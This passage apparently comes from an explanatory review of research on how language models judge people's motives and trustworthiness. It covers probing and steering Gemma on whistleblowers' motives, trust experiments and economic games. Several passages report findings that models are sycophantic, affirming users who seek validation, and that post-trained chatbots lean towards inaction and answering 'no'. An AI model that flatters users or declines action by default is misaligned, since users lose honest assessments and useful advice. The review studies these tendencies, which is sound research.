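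Developers who want to correct the bias need to know whether the model's belief is suppressed or absent. They can draw out a suppressed belief by asking differently or by adjusting the ratings. If the belief is absent, training the model to mention malice more often will produce explanations that don't match what it represents internally.

To separate the two explanations, Wu and Shi built a measure of what Gemma represents from their 70 everyday events, none of which involves medical fraud. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The last sentence gives one of four reasons: Tom believes that rules should be respected, he is worried about the dog, he hopes to move into the larger flat upstairs, or he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. All four versions mention the argument and the larger flat earlier, so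 a probe can't identify the malicious version just by detecting an argument. Three volunteers read the texts, and 98 per cent of their judgements matched the intended motive.

Wu and Shi put each text into the same questionnaire as Dr Bauer's story. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and they recorded Gemma's activations at that point, just before it would produce a number. For each motive they trained a probe to separate the texts that state it from the others. The probe calculates

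score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where each z is one of Gemma's activations, each w is a weight that the probe learns in training, and b is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those for texts that state the motive. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to neuroscience, where researchers decode what a brain represents from scans. A scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, whereas researchers can read every activation in an open model exactly.

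Wu and Shi took the rating from the same point in the same prompt. They averaged the numbers from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability Gemma assigned to each, instead of having it write an answer. If Gemma put 70 per cent on 1 and 30 per cent on 2, for example, its rating was 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. Because both measurements come from the same point, neither wording nor later computation can explain a difference between them.

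A probe score and a rating use different units, so Wu and Shi converted both with the same formula:

position = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive).

The researchers treated duty and intent to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. A position of 1 matches the texts that state the motive, and 0 matches the texts that state its opposite. Suppose that Gemma's average duty rating is 5.0 for texts that state duty and 2.5 for texts that state malice. If it gives Dr Bauer 4.5, his position is (4.5 − 2.5) / (5.0 − 2.5) = 0.8. If the probe puts him at 0.5, his position based on the rating is 0.3 higher than the probe's. A position lower than the probe's would suggest suppression.

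Wu and Shi used only those layers of Gemma where the probe worked on events that were not in its training data and was unaffected by an irrelevant sentence ("Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon"). For the malice probe, they also required that a denial of malice not register as malice. They registered their decision rule before the final run, which used newly invented respondents. They based the decision on the compliance and authorities endings.

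### The readings for the four motives

| Motive | Whom Dr Bauer tells | Internal reading | Rating | Rating minus internal reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Compliance | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Intent to harm | Compliance | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |
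| Duty | Compliance | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | Compliance | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |

For the two malevolent motives, both readings are close to zero and every interval includes zero. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little self-interest or malice in Dr Bauer when he reports, and rates him accordingly. For the two benevolent motives, duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings are far above the internal readings, and the gap is larger for concern for others.

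The conclusion is less secure for intent to harm than for self-interest. Both differences for harm are negative, as suppression would predict, and each lies at the very edge of its own interval. This happens when resampling biases the estimates in one direction. Another standard method corrects for this bias. Applied to the published figures, it gives intervals of about −0.30 to −0.12 for the compliance ending and −0.36 to −0.15 for the authorities ending, which exclude zero. A difference of this size equals roughly a third of a point on the six-point scale, while Gemma's ratings for harm were between half a point and a full point below people's. Suppression may therefore lower Gemma's ratings for harm a little, but it would explain only part of the gap with people's ratings.

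Duty ratings above 1 mean that Gemma agreed more strongly that Dr Bauer acted from duty than it did for characters whose texts stated that motive outright. That looks like exaggeration, although exposing medical fraud may be a clearer case of duty than telling a landlord about a dog. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, the duty rating fell below the internal reading (−0.28 against 0.10), so the rating changed more between speaking up and keeping quiet than the internal reading did.

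### Stated motives, grudges and rivalries

A reading near zero is informative only if the probe would detect the motive when it is there. Wu and Shi tested this by adding a sentence such as "Dr Bauer did this because he wanted to harm Dr Schmitt" (Dr Schmitt is the colleague who committed the fraud). The internal reading for harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, depending on the ending, so the probe does detect stated malice. Gemma's ratings also rose, but only to between 0.52 and 1.02. For at least one ending, then, Gemma's rating was well below the internal reading even though the story stated the malice, which is the pattern suppression would produce.

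They also hinted at motives without stating them. Adding a sentence that gave Dr Bauer a reason to resent Dr Schmitt raised the internal reading for harm by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20, so Gemma can evidently infer some malice from a grudge.

The self-interest probe did worse. When the two physicians were rivals for a position, the self-interest rating rose by 0.50 but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. The rivalry must have affected Gemma's internal state somewhere, because the rating changed, but the probe did not detect this. Similarly, a hint about patients at risk raised the rating for concern for others by 0.27 but the internal reading by only 0.13.

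These results weaken the claim that Gemma exaggerates concern for others. The probes learned from texts that state motives and may be worse at detecting motives that a reader has to infer. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with probes for grammar, which can rely on shallow cues and fail on nonsense sentences with normal grammar. If the probe for concern overlooks inferred concern, an honest rating will look inflated. The evidence that Gemma exaggerates duty is stronger, because a hint about professional duty raised the internal reading by 0.16, twice as much as it raised the rating.

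A probe's reading and a model's answer can also differ because of how the model turns what it represents into an answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examined a small model whose written answers were no better than chance, although a probe could read the correct verdict almost perfectly. Across 90 setups, accuracy depended mostly on how far the model's threshold for giving one answer over the other had shifted. In Wu and Shi's study, a habit of giving high ratings for virtue would cancel out if it raised the ratings for the 70 everyday events equally, but a habit that applied to people who expose fraud and not to Tom would still affect the results.

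### Motives in the model's own words

Rating scales list every motive for the model, including ones it might not have produced unprompted. To compare answers without this prompting, Wu and Shi used responses that 201 people had written, in German, about a parallel case. Stephan, who works for an insurance company, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. The four endings match Dr Bauer's. Gemma read an English translation and completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

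| Ending | Hostile motive: people | Hostile motive: Gemma | Duty: people | Duty: Gemma | Concern for others: people | Concern for others: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 2.1% | 2% | 53.2% | 13% |
| Tells compliance | 11.8% | 0% | 72.5% | 35% | 49.0% | 87% |
| Tells the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 74.1% | 35% | 53.7% | 19% |
| Tells a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 44.9% | 25% | 34.7% | 34% |

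Only 23 of the 201 people mentioned a hostile motive, and Gemma almost never did. Gemma's short answers left less room for a second or third motive, but that can't be the whole explanation, because for the compliance ending it named about as many motives per answer as people did, and none of its 100 completions included a hostile one.

The free answers do not show the same excess of virtuous motives as the ratings. Gemma named duty less often than people did for all three endings in which Stephan reports, and concern for others more often for only one. Its benevolent answers were also unstable. When Wu and Shi added an irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving his favourite armchair, mentions of duty rose from 35 to 72 per cent for the compliance ending but fell from 35 to 9 per cent for the regulator ending. Hostile motives stayed rare, at no more than 7 per cent.

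When the added sentence instead gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55 to 93 per cent of completions. Wu and Shi infer that the model can attribute malice but does so only when the story gives a reason. But Gemma also named a hostile motive in 69 per cent of completions when Stephan kept quiet about his colleagues' misconduct, though it is hard to see how his silence would hurt them. In such cases the model may be repeating the most striking fact in the story, whether or not it explains what he did.

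### Moving the ratings by steering

Wu and Shi also steered Gemma. They built a direction for each motive much as Sun and Zhang did for altruism, by taking the average difference in activations between texts that state the motive and texts that state its opposite. Just before Gemma gave its rating, they added multiples of that difference, pushing the two malevolent motives up and the two benevolent ones down. They looked for the point where Gemma's average rating across the four endings matched people's.

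| Motive | Gemma minus people, before steering | Multiple needed to match people |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | −0.70 | 0.88 |
| Self-interest | −0.89 | 0.92 |
| Concern for others | +0.53 | 0.27 |
| Duty | +0.37 | 0.90 |

Three of the ratings moved smoothly. The duty rating hardly changed up to a multiple of 0.8, where it was still 0.26 above the human level, then fell to 0.80 below it at a multiple of 1.

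No single push made Gemma rate Dr Bauer as people do. At the strength that corrected duty, the rating for concern for others fell from 0.53 above the human level to 0.81 below it. Pushing intent to harm up to the human level also brought self-interest almost exactly to its human level, but it raised concern for others to 0.78 above the human level. Pushing self-interest up raised concern for others to 1.15 above the human level, even though Wu and Shi treat the two motives as opposites. These directions evidently affect more than one motive, and they may partly make Gemma more likely to agree with statements about motives in general.

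The steering directions also differed from the ones the probes use. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have often steered models along directions that probes identified. When Wu and Shi steered Gemma along the malice probe's direction, modest pushes barely moved the rating and very large ones left Gemma unable to answer with a number. The steering results therefore show that something related to malice in Gemma's activations can change its ratings, but not that Gemma uses the particular signal the probe detects.

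### How far the findings reach

The internal readings come from one model of modest size. The Claude models and the five models Wu and Dreher tested gave similarly charitable ratings, but nobody outside the companies that make the closed models can check whether the cause is the same. The 200 invented respondents per ending add little breadth to the evidence, because they are all the same model with a different age, gender or student status in the prompt. Wu and Dreher found that changing a respondent's age by almost 16 years moved the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points.

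The study also can't show where the charitable interpretation came from. Shapira and colleagues' theory that post-training pushes models towards behaviour people approve of would predict something like it. Wu and Shi also ran Gemma's base model, but its ratings differed by only about half a point between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite, which is too little for a useful comparison. The base model's internal readings for malice were no higher than the assistant's, so there is no sign that post-training removed a more suspicious view.

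The most serious gap is that all the comparisons with people involve someone who discovers misconduct at work. A model that rates whistleblowers favorably might not do the same for a landlord who raises the rent or a friend who repays a loan late. Wu and Shi already have material for a broader test. They rewrote their 70 events without the final sentence, so that, for example, Tom reports the dog for no stated reason, and 20 of the events involve no report. If people rated the same texts, researchers could see whether models rate everyone more charitably than people do, or mainly those who report wrongdoing.

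### Whether people are too suspicious

Each model was prompted to answer as a particular member of the German public would, so the human ratings are the right standard for that task, and the models failed to predict people's level of suspicion. But someone who asks a chatbot about a real colleague wants to know why the colleague acted, and people may be wrong about that.

Research on real whistleblowers gives the models some support. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed a survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen wrongdoing, it compared 1,764 who reported it with 1,312 who kept quiet. Of 14 factors, including fear of reprisal and job satisfaction, concern for others had the strongest link with reporting. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32,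 which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent.

The models were therefore right to assume that people who report wrongdoing care more about others than people who keep quiet, whereas the people who rated Dr Bauer saw little or no difference. But the real difference is modest, and some of the models assumed a very large one.

People were most suspicious when Dr Bauer went to a newspaper. In the federal survey, the 359 employees who reported outside the usual internal channels showed no less concern for others than those who reported internally, and no more interest in bonuses or promotion. In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers what would predict whether a colleague blows the whistle. The workers ranked concern for others ninth of the 14 factors, although it was one of only two that predicted their own willingness to report.

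This evidence doesn't settle whether Dr Bauer's human judges were too harsh. The federal employees described their own values afterwards and may have flattered themselves, and the researchers didn't measure grudges or a wish to do harm. The outside channels included unions and the police as well as the press. Dungan and colleagues also cite an estimate that whistleblowers may seek some benefit for themselves in nearly half of all cases, so people's ratings for self-interest may be closer to the truth than the models'.

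A hospital manager who asks a chatbot why Dr Bauer went to the newspaper may well get a fairer answer than from Dr Bauer's colleagues. But if Dr Bauer has a grudge and the manager forgets to mention it, the chatbot is unlikely to raise the possibility.

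## Deciding how far to trust a particular person

A model with a low opinion of people in general could still trust a particular person after reading good things about him. When a user describes a friend who cheated him, the model can judge the friend by those details, which are more specific than its assumptions about people in general.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) built this distinction into a theory of trust between people at work, which several research groups have since applied to language models. In the theory, a person's propensity is her general willingness to trust others. It affects how far she trusts a stranger and still has some effect once she knows more about him. Wrightsman's scale measures something close to propensity, so the low scores that Ni and colleagues reported don't show how models treat people they have information about.

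### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In this theory, trust in a particular person also depends on three qualities that person appears to have: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in the relevant area, so a company may trust an engineer with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable.

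Mayer and colleagues illustrate the theory with an employee deciding whether to confide in a mentor. An able and honest mentor with no attachment to her might use what she says about her mistakes to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company could damage her career by telling the wrong people. So a lack of any one quality can undermine trust.

They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, which takes more than being able to predict what he will do. An employee whose boss always punishes people for bringing him bad news can predict his reaction perfectly, so she keeps bad news to herself.

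### Five decisions about invented people

Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover first posted *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* in April 2025 and have since revised it. The paper applied the theory to five models in five scenarios. The models rated a manager, chose how much to lend a small-business owner and how much to donate to the founder of a non-profit, judged a guide for a trip, and decided how long to leave a child with a babysitter. The descriptions of these people varied in competence (Lerman and Dover's word for ability), benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations, an average of 1,728 for each combination of model and scenario. About a thousand people also made the same kinds of decision.

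A model that lends imaginary money has nothing to lose, so it isn't vulnerable in the sense that Mayer and colleagues intended. Lerman and Dover use the term "effective trust" to mean that the model decides as someone who trusted the person would.

In the manager scenario, the models and the participants only had to rate a boss. *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institution, Hebrew University, describes the models' judgements across the scenarios as more rigid than people's and often more extreme. A larger change in a model's ratings need not mean a larger change in trust, because people may doubt that a few sentences prove competence, and some may skim them. For example, if half of a group missed a description and the other half raised their ratings by 3 points, the average would rise by only 1.5.

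The loan and babysitting scenarios are closer to everyday advice because they end in a decision. According to Hebrew University, both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and well-intentioned. A model that distrusted everyone equally would have lent every applicant the same small amount, so these results are evidence against that kind of distrust. However, a model could still distinguish between applicants and lend too little to all of them.

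A model's trust ratings may not match its decisions. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues found that the trust GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 expressed in another AI on a questionnaire poorly predicted how much money they invested with it or how easily it persuaded them. Some of the correlations were strongly negative. The researchers studied trust between models, but their result is a reason to give the loans and babysitting hours more weight than the manager ratings.

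### Separate traits and overall impressions

The people in Lerman and Dover's study tended to form one overall impression. Someone who reads that a manager is competent may also rate her as kinder and more honest, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models rated each of the three traits independently of the others. They also gave kindness more weight than people did.

Treating the traits as separate was reasonable in the experiment because the researchers had varied them separately. It may be less reasonable in an office, where one trait can be evidence about another. For example, a manager who lies about her results is probably less competent than her reported results suggest.

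It would matter more for advice if models also added the traits up, as in the formula

trust = a + b₁ × competence + b₂ × benevolence + b₃ × integrity.

If trust were the simple sum of three traits, each scored from 0 to 10, a skilled, affectionate and thoroughly dishonest babysitter (10, 10 and 0) would earn as much trust as one who is fairly good in every respect (7, 7 and 6). Most parents would disagree, and so would Mayer and colleagues. But a model can rate the three traits separately and still reject every dishonest babysitter, so separate ratings alone don't show that it adds them together.

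A different experiment suggests that at least one model does not. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* asked GPT-4.1 what share of the money a player in the trust game would return to senders of four kinds. Its predictions fit the formula

share returned = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086WC,

where W is 1 for a warm sender and 0 for a cold one, and C is 1 for a competent sender and 0 for an incompetent one. The formula gives 18 per cent for a sender who is neither, 20 per cent for one who is only competent, 35 per cent for one who is only warm and 45 per cent for one who is both. Competence therefore adds less than 2 percentage points for a cold sender and about 10 for a warm one.

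The experiment supports the idea that models give kindness a lot of weight. GPT-4.1 received a description of the person who sent the money and predicted how someone else would repay her. It evidently predicts that people will treat a kind person well, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would predict that a kind person will repay a loan.

### Age, religion and gender

Some of the models' decisions also changed with a person's age, religion or gender when every other detail stayed the same. The differences were clearest in the scenarios about money:

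| Characteristic | Effect on the models' decisions |
|---|---|
| Age | Older people often did better, but in some cases they did worse |
| Religion | A significant effect, especially on amounts of money |
| Gender | An effect in certain models and scenarios only |

One model sometimes rewarded a characteristic that another penalised, and averaging over models can hide such differences. If one model lent an older applicant $1,000 more than a younger one and another lent her $1,000 less, their average would show no effect of age, even though the choice of model would matter a great deal to her. Some scenarios also used older versions of Gemini, so differences in its decisions between scenarios could come from the version instead of the situation.

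Dover describes the models' biases as more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. The models' biases are more systematic partly because human participants have different histories, so their prejudices cancel out to some extent, whereas every run of one model shares that model's biases. This still matters in practice, because a bank that uses one model for every application would apply the same bias each time.

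A model might give an older business owner a smaller loan because it assumes that she has more savings or will retire before she has repaid the money, rather than because it judges her character less favorably. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model how likely she is to repay and how honest she is, or by stating her savings and retirement plans in the description.

These effects make it hard to say that a model trusts or distrusts "humans". The same model may be generous to a sixty-year-old shopkeeper and wary of a younger one with the same accounts, and a general trust score would not show the difference. Here the unstated assumption is about a group of people, and researchers can find it only by changing the group and keeping everything else fixed.

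### How much a general expectation matters

A model that knows nothing about a person can only use a general expectation of how people behave. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* tested 20 models and found that their expectations did not all differ from people's actual behaviour in the same direction. In earlier experiments, people who received money in the trust game returned 37.2 per cent of it on average. The money triples when it is sent, so a sender who gives $10 would get back $11.16 at this rate. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected a lower share than this, but GPT-4.1 did not. The expectations of Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each had two separate peaks, as if the models expected one of two kinds of player, so an average for either model would fall in a range it rarely expects.

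*Social Priors* shows how such an expectation can combine with evidence about a particular player. In this experiment, its prosocial and antisocial models were copies of Qwen3-32B trained on documents about mostly helpful or mostly exploitative AI users. They also played the trust game with $10 each, sometimes after seeing a record of the other player's past exchanges. In some games, a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

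| Who decides the return | Record of ten exchanges | Sent by the prosocial model | Sent by the antisocial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of an AI assistant | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model risked money on a device that had returned little in the past, but sent almost nothing to a person with the same record, so its caution was about people and not about losing money. A good record increased its trust a lot when the other player was presented only as a person, but less when the player was presented as a user of an AI assistant, the group described in its training documents.

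In that second case, both models predicted a return of about $15 if they sent the full $10, yet the antisocial one sent less than half as much. As in the example of the employee with the predictable boss, two parties can make the same forecast but risk different amounts on it. Researchers who ask a model only for forecasts could miss this kind of distrust.

Other results were less consistent. Without a record of past behavior, even the antisocial model sent more than the original Qwen did, despite reporting low trust on a questionnaire. The same training gave OLMo a weaker preference for the device ($3.5, against $1.5 for a person with the same exploitative record). These models also learned their expectations from documents written for the purpose, so the experiment shows how a general distrust of people would affect a model's decisions, not whether ordinary models have that distrust.

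### What models assume about the user

A chatbot most often has to judge its own user, who may claim to be a nurse or say that he has already tried the obvious remedy. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) apply Mayer and colleagues' theory to this case. They count an assistant as trusting a user when it acts on a claim it can't check.

Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations for the study that raised doubts about a user's ability, benevolence or integrity. Each ended with two helpful replies, only one of which relied on the user's word. For example, a user might say that he has backed up his laptop and ask how to reinstall the operating system. The trusting reply would start with the reinstallation, while the distrustful one would first explain how to check the backup.

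Lasnier and colleagues used 1,800 of these pairs to learn steering directions for six open models, then tested the directions on the other 200. Another model compared the steered replies with ordinary ones and judged them more trusting when the steering was positive and less trusting when it was negative. The effect appeared whether the researchers steered a model while it processed the user's message or while it wrote the reply, but the directions they learned for the two stages had little in common. There may be several ways to make a model's replies more trusting, and the researchers do not claim to have found a unique direction for trust.

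A model can believe what a user says about the facts and still misjudge what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models for the three most likely descriptions of the person writing. Sycophancy here means affirming users when they need an honest assessment. One set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only writers who had behaved badly. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28 per cent of GPT-4o's answers about these writers and 27 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

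The assumption also affects replies. When Cheng and colleagues steered two Llama models towards assumptions such as "the user is seeking validation" or "the user is right", the models offered more emotional validation. They offered less when steered to assume that the user wanted information or practical help. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models steered to assume that the user wanted objectivity became more evasive.

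They suggest that models learn this picture of users from conversations between people, but that people want something different from a machine than from each other. For questions that indirectly asked for reassurance, participants said in 94 per cent of answers that someone asking another person wanted emotional support or encouragement. They said in only 58 per cent that they would expect this from an AI. For posts from the forum, the figures were 68 and 54 per cent. The wording of the questions may account for part of the gap, since one asked what the writer was seeking and the other what kind of support the participant would expect. In a further test that asked about the writer's intent in both cases, participants again associated messages to an AI more with information and practical help.

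A more suspicious model may not serve users better. The antisocial models in *Social Priors* were the least sycophantic, but they attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other versions. Their judgments also changed more slowly after they saw a user's earlier requests.

Trust in the user can also affect how a model judges somebody else. When a user describes a friend who cheated him, the model has only his side of the story. If it believes him and assumes he wants support, it may advise him to end the friendship even if it doesn't have a low opinion of people in general. To test for this, researchers could write two accounts of the same dispute, one from the user and one from the friend, and see whether the model sides with whoever is writing.

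## Advice on cooperation, reward and punishment

A user deciding whether to trust a friend can look at what that friend has done. A government writing rules for a million strangers can't assess each one, so its rules depend much more on an assumption about people in general. If most people cooperate when trusted, heavy enforcement wastes money and goodwill. If they don't, some will exploit a trusting policy. A chatbot that helps an official design a benefit scheme may rely on such an assumption without stating it.

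### How the better policy depends on the share of honest people

Suppose a town offers emergency grants of $500 and receives 1,000 applications. It can pay everyone who claims to qualify, or it can check every claim. Checking costs $80 per application and catches every false claim, but the paperwork makes one in ten honest applicants give up. The town counts each of them as a loss of $500. If p is the share of applicants who are honest,

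loss from trusting = $500,000 × (1 − p)

loss from checking = $80,000 + $50,000 × p.

If 90 per cent of applicants are honest, trusting them loses $50,000 and checking them loses $125,000. If only 60 per cent are honest, trusting loses $200,000 and checking loses $110,000. Trusting is the better policy only when more than about 76 per cent are honest, so an adviser who is too cynical or too trusting can recommend the wrong policy even if their arithmetic is correct.

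The recommendation also depends on values. If the town counts each honest applicant who gives up as a loss of $1,500, because a family may lose its home, the recommended policy changes at about 65 per cent instead. Two advisers who value that loss differently could therefore agree that 70 per cent of applicants are honest and still recommend different policies.

### Advice about sacrifices for the group

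Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared the responses of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 to 22 problems with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether a household should save water during a drought.

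In the collective action problems, the models favoured the altruistic option more often than people did. But 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that this depended on whether altruism required action. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people, but only about half the time when it meant doing something. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

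If a model recommended sacrifice because it predicted that other people would do their share, it should recommend sacrifice in both cases. These results therefore suggest a bias towards inaction more than a prediction that others will cooperate. Even consistent advice to cooperate would be ambiguous, since a model might advise a user to save water because it predicts that the neighbours will not.

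The models also tended to recommend inaction in the moral dilemmas, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives the example of legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health, where the models tended to advise keeping the existing law. This bias could easily distort a study of policy advice. A model might advise one state to keep its harsh sentencing rules and another not to introduce them, and so look punitive in the first case and lenient in the second. Researchers could check for this by describing each policy once as existing law and once as a proposed change.

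The wording of the question also mattered. Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked about both doing something and not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people but 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, because the models tended to answer "no" to either version.

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version was biased toward inaction and toward answering "no", but the base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, were not. Post-training may therefore make a model's advice more cautious without changing its assumptions about people.

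### Reward and punishment in a public goods game

Advice about enforcement also depends on whether a model predicts that rewards and punishments will work. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how models use both in a public goods game, where players choose how much to put into a shared pot.

Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members of the group, so that

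payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × total contributions / number of members.

In a group of seven, a player who contributes one token gets back about 0.23 of a token. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although each player would end up with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

Before contributing, each player joined one of two groups. Only one group allowed sanctions, and its members could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Free-riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models.

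| Player | Average contribution | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
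| o3-mini (low effort) | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that models understand deterrence. But a low ratio can come from many rewards as well as from few punishments, and the payoffs help to tell these apart. Rewards only move tokens between players, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, the one spent and the three taken away. Including the 20 tokens available for sanctions,

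average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens per player.

With no punishment, the formula gives GPT-4o a payoff of 48.2, almost exactly what it earned, so it hardly punished anyone. The formula gives Llama 51.2, 4.4 more than it earned, so Llama must have spent about one token per player per round on punishment. Its ratio is low because it handed out far more rewards. The four models without extended reasoning also had less reason to punish, since none of their players were free-riders.

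By the same calculation, o3-mini at high effort spent about 2.6 tokens per player on punishment. Its players earned 37 tokens a round on average, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment can cost a group more than it gains from cooperation, although this result comes from a single run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. Free-riding was common in three of the five reasoning set-ups, while o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly contributed moderate amounts. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Contributing nothing is the textbook answer for a selfish player, much as maximising expected value was the textbook answer in the gamble experiments. The researchers ran the games in early 2025, so newer reasoning models may play differently.

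### A game in which models punish more than people

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the gambles study, found that models punish more often than people. A player watched someone divide 30 points with another person. The player could accept the division or give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers compared 1,017 adults with GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

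The odds that o3-mini punished were 11.7 times the odds for people, which would raise a 30 per cent chance to about 83 per cent. People punished more when the division was more unequal and less when punishment cost more. The models already punished a 16 to 14 division at a high rate. That rate barely rose for more unequal divisions, and the cost of punishment affected it less than it did for people.

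Some of this severity came from requiring players to report their feelings before deciding. When Liu, Dai and colleagues left this step out, both people and models punished less, and three of the four models changed more than people did.

DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't be the only reason the results differ. A more likely reason is that the games offered different options, so a model may look lenient in one game and severe in another. In the public goods game, a player could reward good behaviour or join the other group, while in this game a player could only punish unfairness or accept it.

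The second game also reveals little about whether a model thinks offenders can change. The players were anonymous and met only once, so punishment could not reform the divider or protect anyone later. A model can punish the divider because it follows a strict fairness rule, without assuming the divider would be unfair again.

### From playing a game to giving advice

The same choice in a game can also come from opposite expectations. When o1-mini contributed nothing, it noted that the others had usually contributed about 10 tokens, so it was taking advantage of cooperation it expected to continue. Another player might contribute nothing because it expected everyone else to do the same. If both players advised a government, the first might see less need for enforcement than the second.

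Advice also depends on who is asking. A model that expects people to free-ride could tell a selfish player to keep her tokens and tell the organiser to introduce punishments. Neither recommendation would reveal how the model itself would play. Models' choices also vary between games. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann and colleagues (2025) tested models in games where the ethical choice conflicted with the profitable one, and no model consistently behaved morally.

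In a more direct test, researchers could describe the public goods game to a model, say that the players are people, and ask how much they would contribute with and without sanctions. They could also ask which version the model would recommend to the organiser. They could then compare the forecast with the human results and check whether the recommendation follows from the forecast.

### Preferences among policies

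Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, including 136 American policy proposals. They used each model's choices to score the proposals, with a larger difference between two scores meaning a more reliable preference. The scores correctly predicted 92 per cent of the policy choices they had set aside for testing.

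Six of the seven models placed expanding the death penalty among their bottom three proposals. Five placed a larger child tax credit among their top three, and four did the same for a proposal to end mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent offences and decriminalise marijuana. The seven models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

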